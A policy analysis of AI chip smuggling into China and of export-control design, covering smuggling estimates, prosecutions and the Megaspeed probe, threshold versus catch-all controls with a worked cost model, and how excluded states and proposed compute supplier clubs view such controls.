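The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

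CNAS modeled two re-export routes with a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each unknown quantity and records the spread of results. In one route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, real cloud companies buy large volumes from server makers and re-export a portion. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

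Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and gives a higher estimate. Its median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power and roughly 10 billion TPP, about as much as the TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei. In Epoch AI's model, the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to newer chips.

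Epoch AI, a research organization, averaged two calculations. The first adds up publicly alleged cases of diversion, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales up the result for undetected cases, giving about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each handles, giving about 700,000.

The scaling is the weakest step. Epoch AI's median assumption is that the public knows of a quarter of all diversion, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were 80 percent, total diversion would be 1.25 times the known amount, but if it were 10 percent, the total would be ten times the known amount. The known cases are also concentrated in two companies, which account for nearly 90 percent of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, one of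 the two.

The calculations also rely on earlier work. Epoch AI took its figures for sellers and their volumes largely from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The rough agreement between the estimates is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range represents about one and a half times the TPP of the H20 order that the United States stopped in 2025. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

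### The prosecutions

By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Most of the allegations have not reached a verdict.

The largest case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 80,000 by Epoch AI's count, to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of servers to China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the front company had no room to store or use so many servers. BIS had put a hold on shipments to it long before the indictment became public.

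Payments were central to an earlier case. Strohm and Shepard, in *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips*, describe charges from August 2025 against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small California exporter. The company sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but companies in Hong Kong and China paid for them. Epoch AI counts about 1,600 H100s in this case.

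Other cases reveal less about how investigators found them:

- In November 2025, prosecutors charged four men with exporting 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. Officers stopped two further shipments, according to CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S.*
- In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty. Savov, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, does not explain how the investigation began.
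- In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reported the recent arrest of a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million of chips.

Singapore has brought its own case against Aperia, a cloud company that had been an official Nvidia partner. Police announced fraud charges against three Aperia companies in July 2026, according to *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026). The charges allege that Aperia officers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

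### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation into it, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after what the departments called "proactive monitoring" turned up suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean officials in June. The departments announced no charges.

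The main public evidence of diversion comes from a Bloomberg investigation, cited by Epoch AI, which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, but some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion (UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*). Megaspeed also denies illegal transfers and says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia and Nvidia found no violations (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*).

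Megaspeed's largest customer is reportedly Alibaba, which rents computing power from it. A large purchase by Megaspeed could therefore be meant for smuggling or for renting, which many companies considered lawful until the November 2026 rule.

Bloomberg also found smuggled servers in a Shanghai data center with links to Megaspeed. Chinese companies had pledged the equipment as security for loans, and lenders' filings recorded the details. El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026) reports that one group of 193 servers included 22 with H800 chips that Dell had sold to Aperia. A later filing listed a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that the rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte, declined to name the original buyer. The filings are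 strong evidence that controlled chips reached Shanghai, but not that Megaspeed sent them.

### Four transactions under seven instruments

Suppose a private AI developer in China, with no link to weapons, wants more computing power in December 2026. It could get it in four ways:

- **Below the threshold:** It openly buys 5,000 chips like the H20, designed to fall just outside entry 3A090.
- **False end user:** A Malaysian company buys 2,000 H200s, declares that it will keep them for local customers, and sends them to China.
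- **Rented compute:** The developer rents 2,000 H200s in a Japanese data center.
- **False declaration:** A front company in Singapore orders a powerful AI chip from a foundry and declares that it is a weaker product.

The table shows how each instrument applies to these transactions. "If known" means that the control applies only if the seller or foundry knows the relevant facts or is aware that they are highly probable.

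| Instrument | Below the threshold | False end user | Rented compute | False declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US listed threshold | No | License needed, but BIS may believe the buyer | No | Yes, but the lie hides the chip's performance |
| Australia Group catch-all | No | No | No | No |
| EU Article 4 catch-all | No | No | No | No |
| US supercomputer control | If known | If known | No | If known |
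| US data-center control | No | If known | If known | If known |
| "Is informed" letter | Yes, if BIS acts | Yes, if BIS acts | Yes, if BIS acts | Yes, if BIS acts |
| Foundry rule | No, if the designer is approved | No | No | Yes, unless the front passes as a trusted designer |

The Australia Group and EU rows are empty because the developer's purpose is commercial. Both catch-all controls would apply to some of these transactions if the computing power were for nerve agents. The EU's control list also covers the H200, but Article 4 applies only to unlisted items.

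The letter is the only instrument with a "yes" in every column, but BIS has to learn of the transaction before it can send one, and the letter binds only the company that receives it.

Officials know who is buying chips below the threshold, and the question is whether the law should cover those sales. BIS could redraw the threshold. Renting raised a similar problem until November 2026, when the new rule covered it in section 744.24. But a data center can still hide its customer, so part of the problem is now identifying the customer rather than wording the law.

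### Why redrafting doesn't stop smuggling

The law already covers exports that use a false end user. The chips in the prosecutions above were mainly A100s, H100s, H200s and the newer B200s, all of which were above the listed thresholds at the time, so sending them to China required a license. If BIS had halved the threshold, these chips would still have needed a license, and the smugglers would still have shipped them without one.

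A lower threshold could even increase smuggling, because it takes away lawful substitutes. Allen told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023, when BIS extended the threshold to the A800 and H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. The Financial Times reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, after the United States restricted the H20. The restrictions clearly gave buyers an incentive to smuggle, but demand for AI chips was also growing quickly, so the timing doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the smuggling.

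A broader catch-all doesn't help much either. It could require a license for unlisted chips or for more uses, but a deceived seller doesn't know the requirement applies, and a smuggler who does know will ignore it. If the charges against Aperia are true, Dell, Supermicro and Asus asked who would use their servers and got a false answer, which a wider list of forbidden uses would not have prevented.

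The missing element is verification, which means checking a declaration against evidence that the person making it doesn't control. In the ALX case, investigators could compare shipments with payments. The alleged front company in the Supermicro case bought more servers than it could house, and the doubts about Megaspeed come from comparing imports with installed chips. Bloomberg traced the Shanghai servers by matching serial numbers in loan filings with a sale by Dell. Each comparison needed two records that different parties had made for different purposes.

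CNAS proposes making such comparisons routine. One proposal would have companies notify BIS of every export, re-export or change of ownership of a controlled chip. This could let officials identify the first buyer of the Gigabyte rack without relying on the manufacturer's voluntary cooperation. A second proposal would have chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and BIS could make periodic proof a license condition.

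Verification still needs a legal requirement behind it. Even if BIS had known the location of every H20 in China in 2024, it would have had no grounds under entry 3A090 to object to most of them.

### Kaplow on rules and standards

If verification matters for both kinds of control, the choice between a threshold and a catch-all depends on other costs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives an economic account of this choice. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers decide a rule's content before people act, while an official or judge decides a standard's content afterwards. A rule usually costs more to write, but a standard costs more to use because each person has to predict what it requires and each official has to work out how it applies.

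The TPP threshold is a rule, because BIS made the difficult decisions when it wrote the formula and an exporter can now apply it with a data sheet. The test for an "is informed" letter, "unacceptable risk", is a standard. It took little work to write, but officials have to investigate a buyer each time they use it.

A rule therefore saves officials money when thousands of sales raise the same question, because they only have to answer it once. If the question comes up twice a year, writing the rule may cost more than deciding both cases. Kaplow also predicts that people will follow the law more closely when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which is another advantage of using a threshold with honest sellers.

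He treats the amount of detail as a separate choice from whether to use a rule or a standard. A rule can be complicated, like the overlapping performance bands of entry 3A090, and a standard can be simple. So BIS can make its threshold more precise without turning it into a catch-all, as it did when it added performance density.

Export licensing complicates Kaplow's analysis because it lets officials apply a standard before the goods leave. The seller gets an answer in time to act on it, though officials still have to study each case. More importantly, Kaplow is concerned with the effort of learning what the law requires. A smuggler usually knows that already, and the hard part is finding out what the smuggler did. Kaplow's analysis is therefore more useful for chips near the threshold and for rented compute than for cases involving a false end user.

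### A simple cost formula

A government can compare two instruments by adding up three kinds of cost: diversion that it misses, legitimate trade that it blocks, and administration. For one year:

Cost = F + N × [d × m × H + (1 − d) × b × L + a]

The letters stand for:

- F: the fixed cost of writing and updating the control
- N: the number of proposed sales
- d: the share of those sales that would end in diversion
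- m: the share of diversions that the control misses
- H: the harm from one missed diversion
- b: the share of legitimate sales that the control blocks
- L: the loss from one blocked legitimate sale
- a: the cost of administration per sale, for the seller and the government together

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 10 percent of proposed sales would end in diversion, that each missed diversion does $1 million of harm, and that each blocked legitimate sale costs $100,000. The two instruments differ as follows:

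| Invented value | Threshold | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Diversions missed (m) | 50% | 40% |
| Legitimate sales blocked (b) | 10% | 20% |
| Administration per sale (a) | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Fixed cost per year (F) | $6 million | $1 million |

For each proposed sale, the threshold costs $50,000 in missed diversion, $9,000 in blocked trade and $1,000 in administration, or $60,000 in all. The catch-all costs $40,000 in missed diversion, $18,000 in blocked trade and $12,000 in administration, or $70,000 in all. Maintaining the threshold costs $6 million a year, compared with $1 million for the catch-all, so their total costs are equal at 500 sales a year. The catch-all is cheaper below that number ($8 million against $12 million at 100 sales), and the threshold is cheaper above it ($126 million against $141 million at 2,000 sales).

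This is Kaplow's point about frequency, but the other values can outweigh it. If chip designers find a way around the threshold and its miss rate rises from 50 to 60 percent, its cost per sale rises to $70,000. The threshold then has no per-sale advantage to offset its higher fixed cost, so the catch-all is cheaper at any volume. The catch-all is also cheaper at any volume if the miss rates stay at their original values but a missed diversion causes $2 million of harm instead of $1 million. People who disagree about thresholds may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous a diverted chip is, which administrative data cannot settle.

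Now suppose officials add verification to either instrument, and verification halves missed diversion but costs another $5,000 per sale. The threshold's cost falls from $60,000 to $40,000 per sale, and the catch-all's from $70,000 to $55,000. With these numbers, adding verification saves more than switching instruments. With the threshold, verification pays for itself only if more than 2 percent of proposed sales would end in diversion.

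The formula leaves out some important effects. Buyers respond to controls, so the miss rate will change, and harm probably doesn't rise in proportion to the number of diversions. A thousand chips spread among ten companies may do less harm than a thousand in one cluster.

### Limits of the knowledge trigger

The US definition of knowledge covers willful avoidance of facts, but BIS still has to distinguish a seller that avoided the facts from one that was careless or was deceived by a convincing lie. The seller can cite a signed end-user statement, a real data center and a customer that pays on time.

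Proof is also slow to gather, even when officials are suspicious. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, relaying a New York Times report, describes a BIS official's visit to Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in September 2024. American officials were worried that Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes, since somebody could ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. More than two years later, the investigation was still open.

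Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times, reports that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. If her account is right, the government failed to act on information it already had, and a better definition of knowledge would not have fixed that.

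BIS also has few resources for this work. CNAS reported in 2025 that the bureau's enforcement budget was about $55 million a year and had fallen in real terms while its responsibilities grew. By comparison, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House requested $313 million for the whole bureau for 2026, up from $191 million. More money would pay for investigators and site visits, but each new license requirement gives the staff more applications to review.

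The government's measures of success don't show whether enforcement is keeping up. The Commerce Department claims that penalties in export control cases have risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration. A few large settlements could produce that increase, and the total doesn't indicate the share of smuggling that investigators find.

### What due-diligence duties can add

The best reply to these objections is that a government can specify what a seller must find out. The data-center control and the foundry rule both do this and count missing answers against the company that ships the chips, so BIS no longer has to prove what an uncooperative customer would have revealed.

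Such duties also help when the customer lies. A false written answer can be a crime in itself, and prosecutors may find it easier to prove than the chips' whole route to China. Singapore's case against Aperia is about false statements to suppliers, so prosecutors there don't have to show that Aperia broke American export rules. CNAS also suggests rewarding whistleblowers, because an employee may know that an answer is false long before an inspector does.

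These duties reduce willful ignorance more than they reduce deception, since an operator with forged customer records will answer every question. Large sellers can compare the answers with power contracts, repair requests and serial numbers, while a small reseller may have only the paperwork. BIS could limit the burden by requiring the most thorough checks only for large orders, but smugglers could then split their orders.

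The right check also depends on the transaction. Location software could expose H200s that a Malaysian buyer has sent to Shanghai, but it wouldn't flag H200s that stay in Japan while a Chinese developer uses them over the internet. To detect that remote use, someone has to check the data center's customer records and measure how much computing power each customer uses.

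## How excluded states see lists and catch-alls

Many of the data centers that Chinese companies rent are in Malaysia and its neighbors, so American officials need those countries' help to check customer records. Governments are more likely to help enforce a control they consider fair. States outside the supplier groups have long argued that the groups' controls are unfair. Their early complaints were mostly about controls on chemicals, laboratory equipment and nuclear technology.

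### The complaint under the weapons treaties

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons ban those weapons and also give their parties a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) points out that neither convention obliges anyone to sell.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, regularly invokes this right. In 2025, Uganda delivered the movement and China's *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* at the annual conference on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statement called for the removal of "discriminatory restrictions such as unilateral coercive measures", which the group argued violate the spirit of the convention and reduce trust among its parties. Under the Biological Weapons Convention,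 Bangladesh has asked for the "non-discriminatory implementation" of the article on peaceful exchange.

Neither passage names the Australia Group, and "unilateral coercive measures" is the usual UN term for sanctions. SIPRI suggests that developing countries may resent sanctions and national export controls more than they resent the supplier groups. But an older grievance concerns the Australia Group itself. In August 1992, Australia told negotiators finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, on the group's behalf, that members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties in full compliance, but the controls are still in place.

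The legal dispute is about a clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention that forbids parties to restrict peaceful chemical trade among themselves in ways "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". A critic can argue that a country that has accepted international inspections should be free to buy chemicals. Supplier states reply that the same treaty forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so they have to check buyers. The suppliers have the better reading, since a government that required no export licences could hardly meet that obligation. However, their argument doesn't by itself justify refusing a buyer without evidence.

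### China's resolutions in the General Assembly

In 2021 China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly and extended it to technology in general. Resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), notes with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist and calls for control arrangements to be "open to participation by all States". It doesn't define "undue", and General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding.

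The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted a second version in December 2022 with 94 votes in favor, and a third, resolution 79/80, in December 2024 by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions. According to SIPRI, 15 states switched to voting yes between the second and third votes, while four stopped voting yes. Only two of the 15 had previously voted against, so China gained its new support mainly from countries that had abstained or hadn't voted.

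In the third version, China softened one demand, asking only that control arrangements be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". But the text also described undue restrictions as increasing and referred to coercive measures that violate international law. In a separate committee vote, 87 states voted to keep one paragraph of the preamble, apparently the one with this language, and 53 voted to delete it (UN General Assembly, 2024).

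The General Assembly adopted a fourth version of China's resolution in late 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry linked it to AI. Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过 外交部：构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesman who warned that AI and other new technologies were widening the gap between rich and poor countries, and said nobody wanted a technological "iron curtain".

Some of China's support came from members of the supplier groups. Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa, which each belong to at least one group, voted for the first three versions of the resolution. India and Mexico, both members of the Australia Group, abstained. The votes don't show whether states object more to lists or to catch-alls, because the resolutions criticize restrictions in general.

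Both sides have weaker treaty arguments over AI chips than over chemicals. No treaty bans AI training, and none gives countries a right to trade in computing power comparable to their right to trade in chemicals.

Excluded states object that they have no say when the rules are made, get no reasons when a sale is refused, and can't tell in advance what is allowed. These objections apply differently to lists and catch-alls.

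### No seat when the rules are made

An excluded state has no vote on list entries or catch-all clauses, but it can at least argue about a list. The Australia Group publishes the factors it considers before listing an item, and Brockmann notes that these give outsiders a basis for commenting on existing entries and proposed changes. With a catch-all, the important decision is an official's judgment about one buyer, and outsiders usually hear of it only afterward.

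Membership in a supplier group doesn't always give a state a say in the export controls that affect it. Brazil recently chaired both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, yet it had no vote on the American chip thresholds or on its inclusion among the five countries in the November 2026 rule. Foreign governments can comment on that rule, but it is already in force, so they would be asking BIS to change it.

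Supporters of open participation rarely address the vetoes it would create. The supplier groups decide by consensus, so every new member gets a veto like the one Russia has reportedly used in Wassenaar. If every state could join, a country that wanted an item for a weapons program could help keep it off the list. Giving excluded states a right to comment and receive a written answer would meet part of their objection without creating more vetoes.

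### No reasons for a refusal

A buyer who is refused an H200 can find part of the explanation in the regulations, which give the performance threshold that applies to the chip and the countries to which exports need a license. The regulations may not explain why officials turned down a particular application. In the United States, BIS must normally give the applicant its reasons before a denial becomes final, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. But the applicant is usually the seller, so the buyer may learn only that the sale won't go ahead.

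Catch-alls make it harder than lists do for buyers to find out why they were refused, because a seller that drops an order after a warning may stop answering the buyer's emails. The buyer then can't know whether the problem was its own record, its country, a mistaken identity or the seller's caution, so an honest company can't correct an error.

Governments often have good reasons for not explaining their decisions. An explanation might reveal an informant or show a weapons program which of its front companies to abandon. But some explanations are less sensitive. For example, officials could tell a buyer that they doubt its stated end use without revealing how they came to doubt it.

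Whole countries can have the same complaint. Brockmann explains that Australia Group members discuss specific countries and share risk assessments at a meeting called the Information Exchange. A country under discussion can't attend to give its side. In its June 2026 statement, the Australia Group (2026) named Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries whose activities it had discussed.

### No way to tell in advance

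A published threshold answers this objection best, since a buyer can check a chip against it before ordering. But a chip that passes may be restricted later, as companies that planned around the H800 and the H20 found out.

Under a catch-all, a buyer can read which uses are forbidden but can't be sure how a foreign official will judge its own. A company that orders fermenters to make vaccines doesn't know whether an official in another country will find the order suspicious, or which other orders the official has in mind. Companies in countries with a reputation for weapons programs have the most to fear, because the same order looks worse coming from them.

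Uncertainty also affects purchases that officials would have allowed. A hospital that can't predict whether replacement parts will arrive may buy a worse machine from a supplier in another country. The government that imposed the control has no record of a denial, so it may conclude that the control did no harm.

### Why a predictable list can exclude more buyers

A list that applies to whole countries can harm ordinary trade more than a catch-all. Suppose a Malaysian-owned hospital group wants 100 H200s to analyze scans. Since November 2026 its supplier has needed an American license, even though the group has no Chinese customers and the chips' combined TPP is only about 1.6 million. Under a catch-all for weapons uses, the same sale would normally need no license.

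The country rule also exempts American-owned companies, so an American-owned cloud company next door can receive the same chips without a license.

These controls can discriminate in two ways. A country-based threshold openly treats buyers differently depending on where they are or who owns them. A catch-all formally applies to everyone, but officials may apply it more strictly to buyers from countries they distrust. The second kind is harder to prove, but the first probably affects many more buyers. A state might reasonably prefer a narrow catch-all if it cares mainly about access to chips, or the threshold if it cares mainly about being able to plan.

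### The Australia Group's defense

The Australia Group answers that its work makes trade easier. Its guidelines commit members not to impede trade that couldn't contribute to weapons or terrorism, and its lists are public. In 2026 it argued that effective controls create the trust needed for trade in sensitive goods. A company may indeed be more willing to sell a reactor vessel to a country whose government controls where it goes next.

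The group also presents its controls as a way to carry out the two weapons conventions. In the same statement, members offered to help any state that needs assistance meeting its treaty obligations. They also supported work on a new mechanism for international cooperation under the biological convention, one of developing countries' requests. In 2025, Albania and Montenegro formally adopted the group's standards as non-members, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. Many other non-members use the lists without a formal declaration.

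These are good answers to complaints about the lists. They answer complaints about catch-alls less well, because publishing a clause doesn't make its application predictable. A country may also adopt the lists because it needs access to Western suppliers, so adoption doesn't prove that it considers the system fair.

Defenders of the supplier groups also argue that the groups refuse very few sales. Outsiders can't check this claim for the Australia Group because its exchanges about denials are confidential. Even a complete count of denials could be misleading, because it would omit orders that sellers dropped. If officials refuse 10 of 1,000 applications, the denial rate is 1 percent, but if sellers abandon another 90 orders, the total number of failed sales is 100.

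Useful statistics would separate listed goods from catch-all cases and give the number of warnings, applications, withdrawals and refusals, and how long officials took. Governments could usually publish totals by region and year without identifying anyone. Very small numbers might still reveal who was involved, so some figures would have to cover several years.

SIPRI reports that supplier states in UN debates also cite studies that find a positive correlation between adopting export controls and taking part in high-technology trade. The correlation is weak evidence, because countries with more advanced industries also have more reason to adopt controls. SIPRI itself more persuasively describes supply-side restrictions as one obstacle among many, and sanctions as often more important than export controls. If SIPRI is right, reforming the Australia Group would remove only part of what the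 Non-Aligned Movement objects to.

### Catch-alls outside the supplier groups

Malaysia and China both have catch-alls. Malaysia belongs to none of the four supplier groups, but section 12 of its Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers unlisted items. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such an item is for a restricted activity must notify the authorities at least 30 days before it leaves Malaysia. The act defines these activities in terms of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems.

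In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry relied on this section when it announced a permit requirement for the export, transit and transshipment through the country of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The ministry described the requirement as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to its list. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, importing the chips still requires no license.

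Malaysia's requirement is an odd use of a catch-all because it picks out goods by performance and country of origin, as a list would, while the section behind it depends on a suspected weapons use. An exporter sending H200s to an online shop in Jakarta might reasonably ask which test applies. Malaysia acted faster this way but left its requirement less clear, much as BIS does when it sends a letter before it has a rule.

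China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, has a broader clause. Under Article 12, an exporter of unlisted goods, technology or services needs a license if it knows or should know, or if the authorities have told it, that the export may involve one of these risks:

- harm to China's national security and interests
- use in weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems
- use in nuclear, biological or chemical terrorism

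The clause has a knowledge trigger and a notice trigger, and "should know" makes it stricter than the Australia Group's rule. The phrase "national security and interests" gives officials far more freedom than a reference to chemical weapons would. A foreign factory that depends on an unlisted Chinese part can't know in advance what might harm China's interests.

China has also claimed the kind of extraterritorial reach it criticizes in American law. In October 2025 it announced license requirements for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them the next month under a truce with the United States.

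Malaysia and China evidently find catch-alls useful, as the suppliers do, because no list can name everything. This weakens the idea that catch-alls are illegitimate in themselves, but it doesn't make the complaints about foreign controls insincere. A government can believe that it needs a catch-all and still object to being subject to one it had no part in writing.

### How governments responded to the November 2026 rule

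China rejected the whole American rule on remote access. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition", threatened countermeasures and asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reported that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. The statements didn't address the 12 million TPP limit or how BIS would count linked data centers. China objected to facing any threshold, so a clearer one would not have answered its objection.

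The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an IFP forecast, made before the rule, that rented foreign data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent. The article also describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. China could therefore see the rule as a breach of that bargain, whatever its terms.

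Malaysia accepted the rule in practice and asked for explanations. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators that anyone who wants American chips must follow American rules. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially set out the requirements. He also said "we cannot simply accuse" and wanted documents before accepting that tenants had re-exported chips.

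On 1 December, Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. For more than a year, Malaysia had required permits for chips leaving the country, but it had no full record of the chips coming in, which made it hard for customs officers to notice when a server was missing.

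Malaysia's government is planning disclosure rules to fill this gap. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that data centers would have to declare only the chips that American export controls cover. A change made in Washington could therefore alter what an operator in Johor has to report. The trade ministry was still collecting information on Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in the article says that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that companies which only rent out space and power may not know who uses the computers.

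Malaysia has a lot to lose from a broad interpretation of the rule. Industry sources estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst case from the bank CIMB, in which six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The second finance minister promised, "We will comply," and played down the damage.

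An opposition member of Malaysia's Parliament asked whether a trade agreement with the United States would oblige Malaysia to follow American sanctions on China, its largest trading partner. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* notes that the agreement has an article on alignment with US export controls. The deputy trade minister stressed that Malaysia would review suspicious shipments itself, under Malaysian law.

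Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong similarly said that his country doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but, to protect its reputation, acts against businesses that use it to evade them. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that he offered to facilitate American checks on companies there. He also argued that trade figures are misleading. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1 percent of the chips were used there, because most went straight to other destinations.

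Singapore wants local users to keep their access, and its digital minister discussed practical arrangements for this with the head of BIS the day after the announcement. A few days before the rule appeared, however, Singaporean authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

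Brazil had signaled unease with export controls before it became one of the five countries. It abstained on China's resolution in 2022 but voted for it in 2024. That vote concerned restrictions on peaceful technology in general, so it doesn't show what Brazil thinks of a rule that came two years later. Still, if the United States wants help from countries in Brazil's position, it will be asking governments that have publicly questioned the system. So far it has offered them a comment period and a license application.

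## Ways to make a catch-all predictable in a compute supplier club

Countries such as Malaysia and Brazil would have more reason to help enforce chip controls if they could predict what those controls allow. Several researchers have proposed a compute supplier club, a group of states that make AI chips or chipmaking tools and agree on who may buy them. Some want an informal body like the Australia Group, and others want a treaty. The two most detailed proposals rely on numbers and lists of trusted countries, and neither includes a catch-all.

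### What the proposals would control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations in total. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a TPP of about 253,000) would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The American limit on rented computing power is 47 times higher than that threshold.

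The draft doesn't need a catch-all for states outside the coalition. They would face a presumption of denial for AI chips, and members couldn't sell them any other chip made on a 28-nanometer process or better without the coalition's authorization. Members get a presumption of approval for AI chips, but they must announce each transfer 14 days ahead, and the coalition's technical body must approve it. The articles on chips don't list grounds for refusal, and the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions. A member could therefore lose a shipment with less explanation than under a catch-all, which specifies a forbidden use.

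*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import large quantities of the best chips only if a new international agency found that it complied with safeguards on AI development. The agency would assess the country, not the buyer or its project. A state that failed could regain access by fixing the problem, which makes the system fairly predictable. Belfield concedes that critics may find it as unfair as the nuclear treaty, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia could resent it.

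*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses both performance and end-use tests. Its proposal would limit which buyers and destinations get high-performance chips and how many they get, and would add end-use reports, inspections and shared information about denied licenses. The end-use checks apply only to chips that are already controlled, so they are not a catch-all.

Other proposals give less detail:

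- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites the Australia Group as a model, but what it carries over to AI is control of chips and the components used to make them.
- O'Keefe, in an essay for Lawfare, suggests that the United States and its allies share the benefits of safe AI and use export controls on hardware and cloud computing to stop nonmembers from undercutting their safety rules.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared list of controlled countries, in effect a license from an international authority, and warns that a country could later break the agreement.

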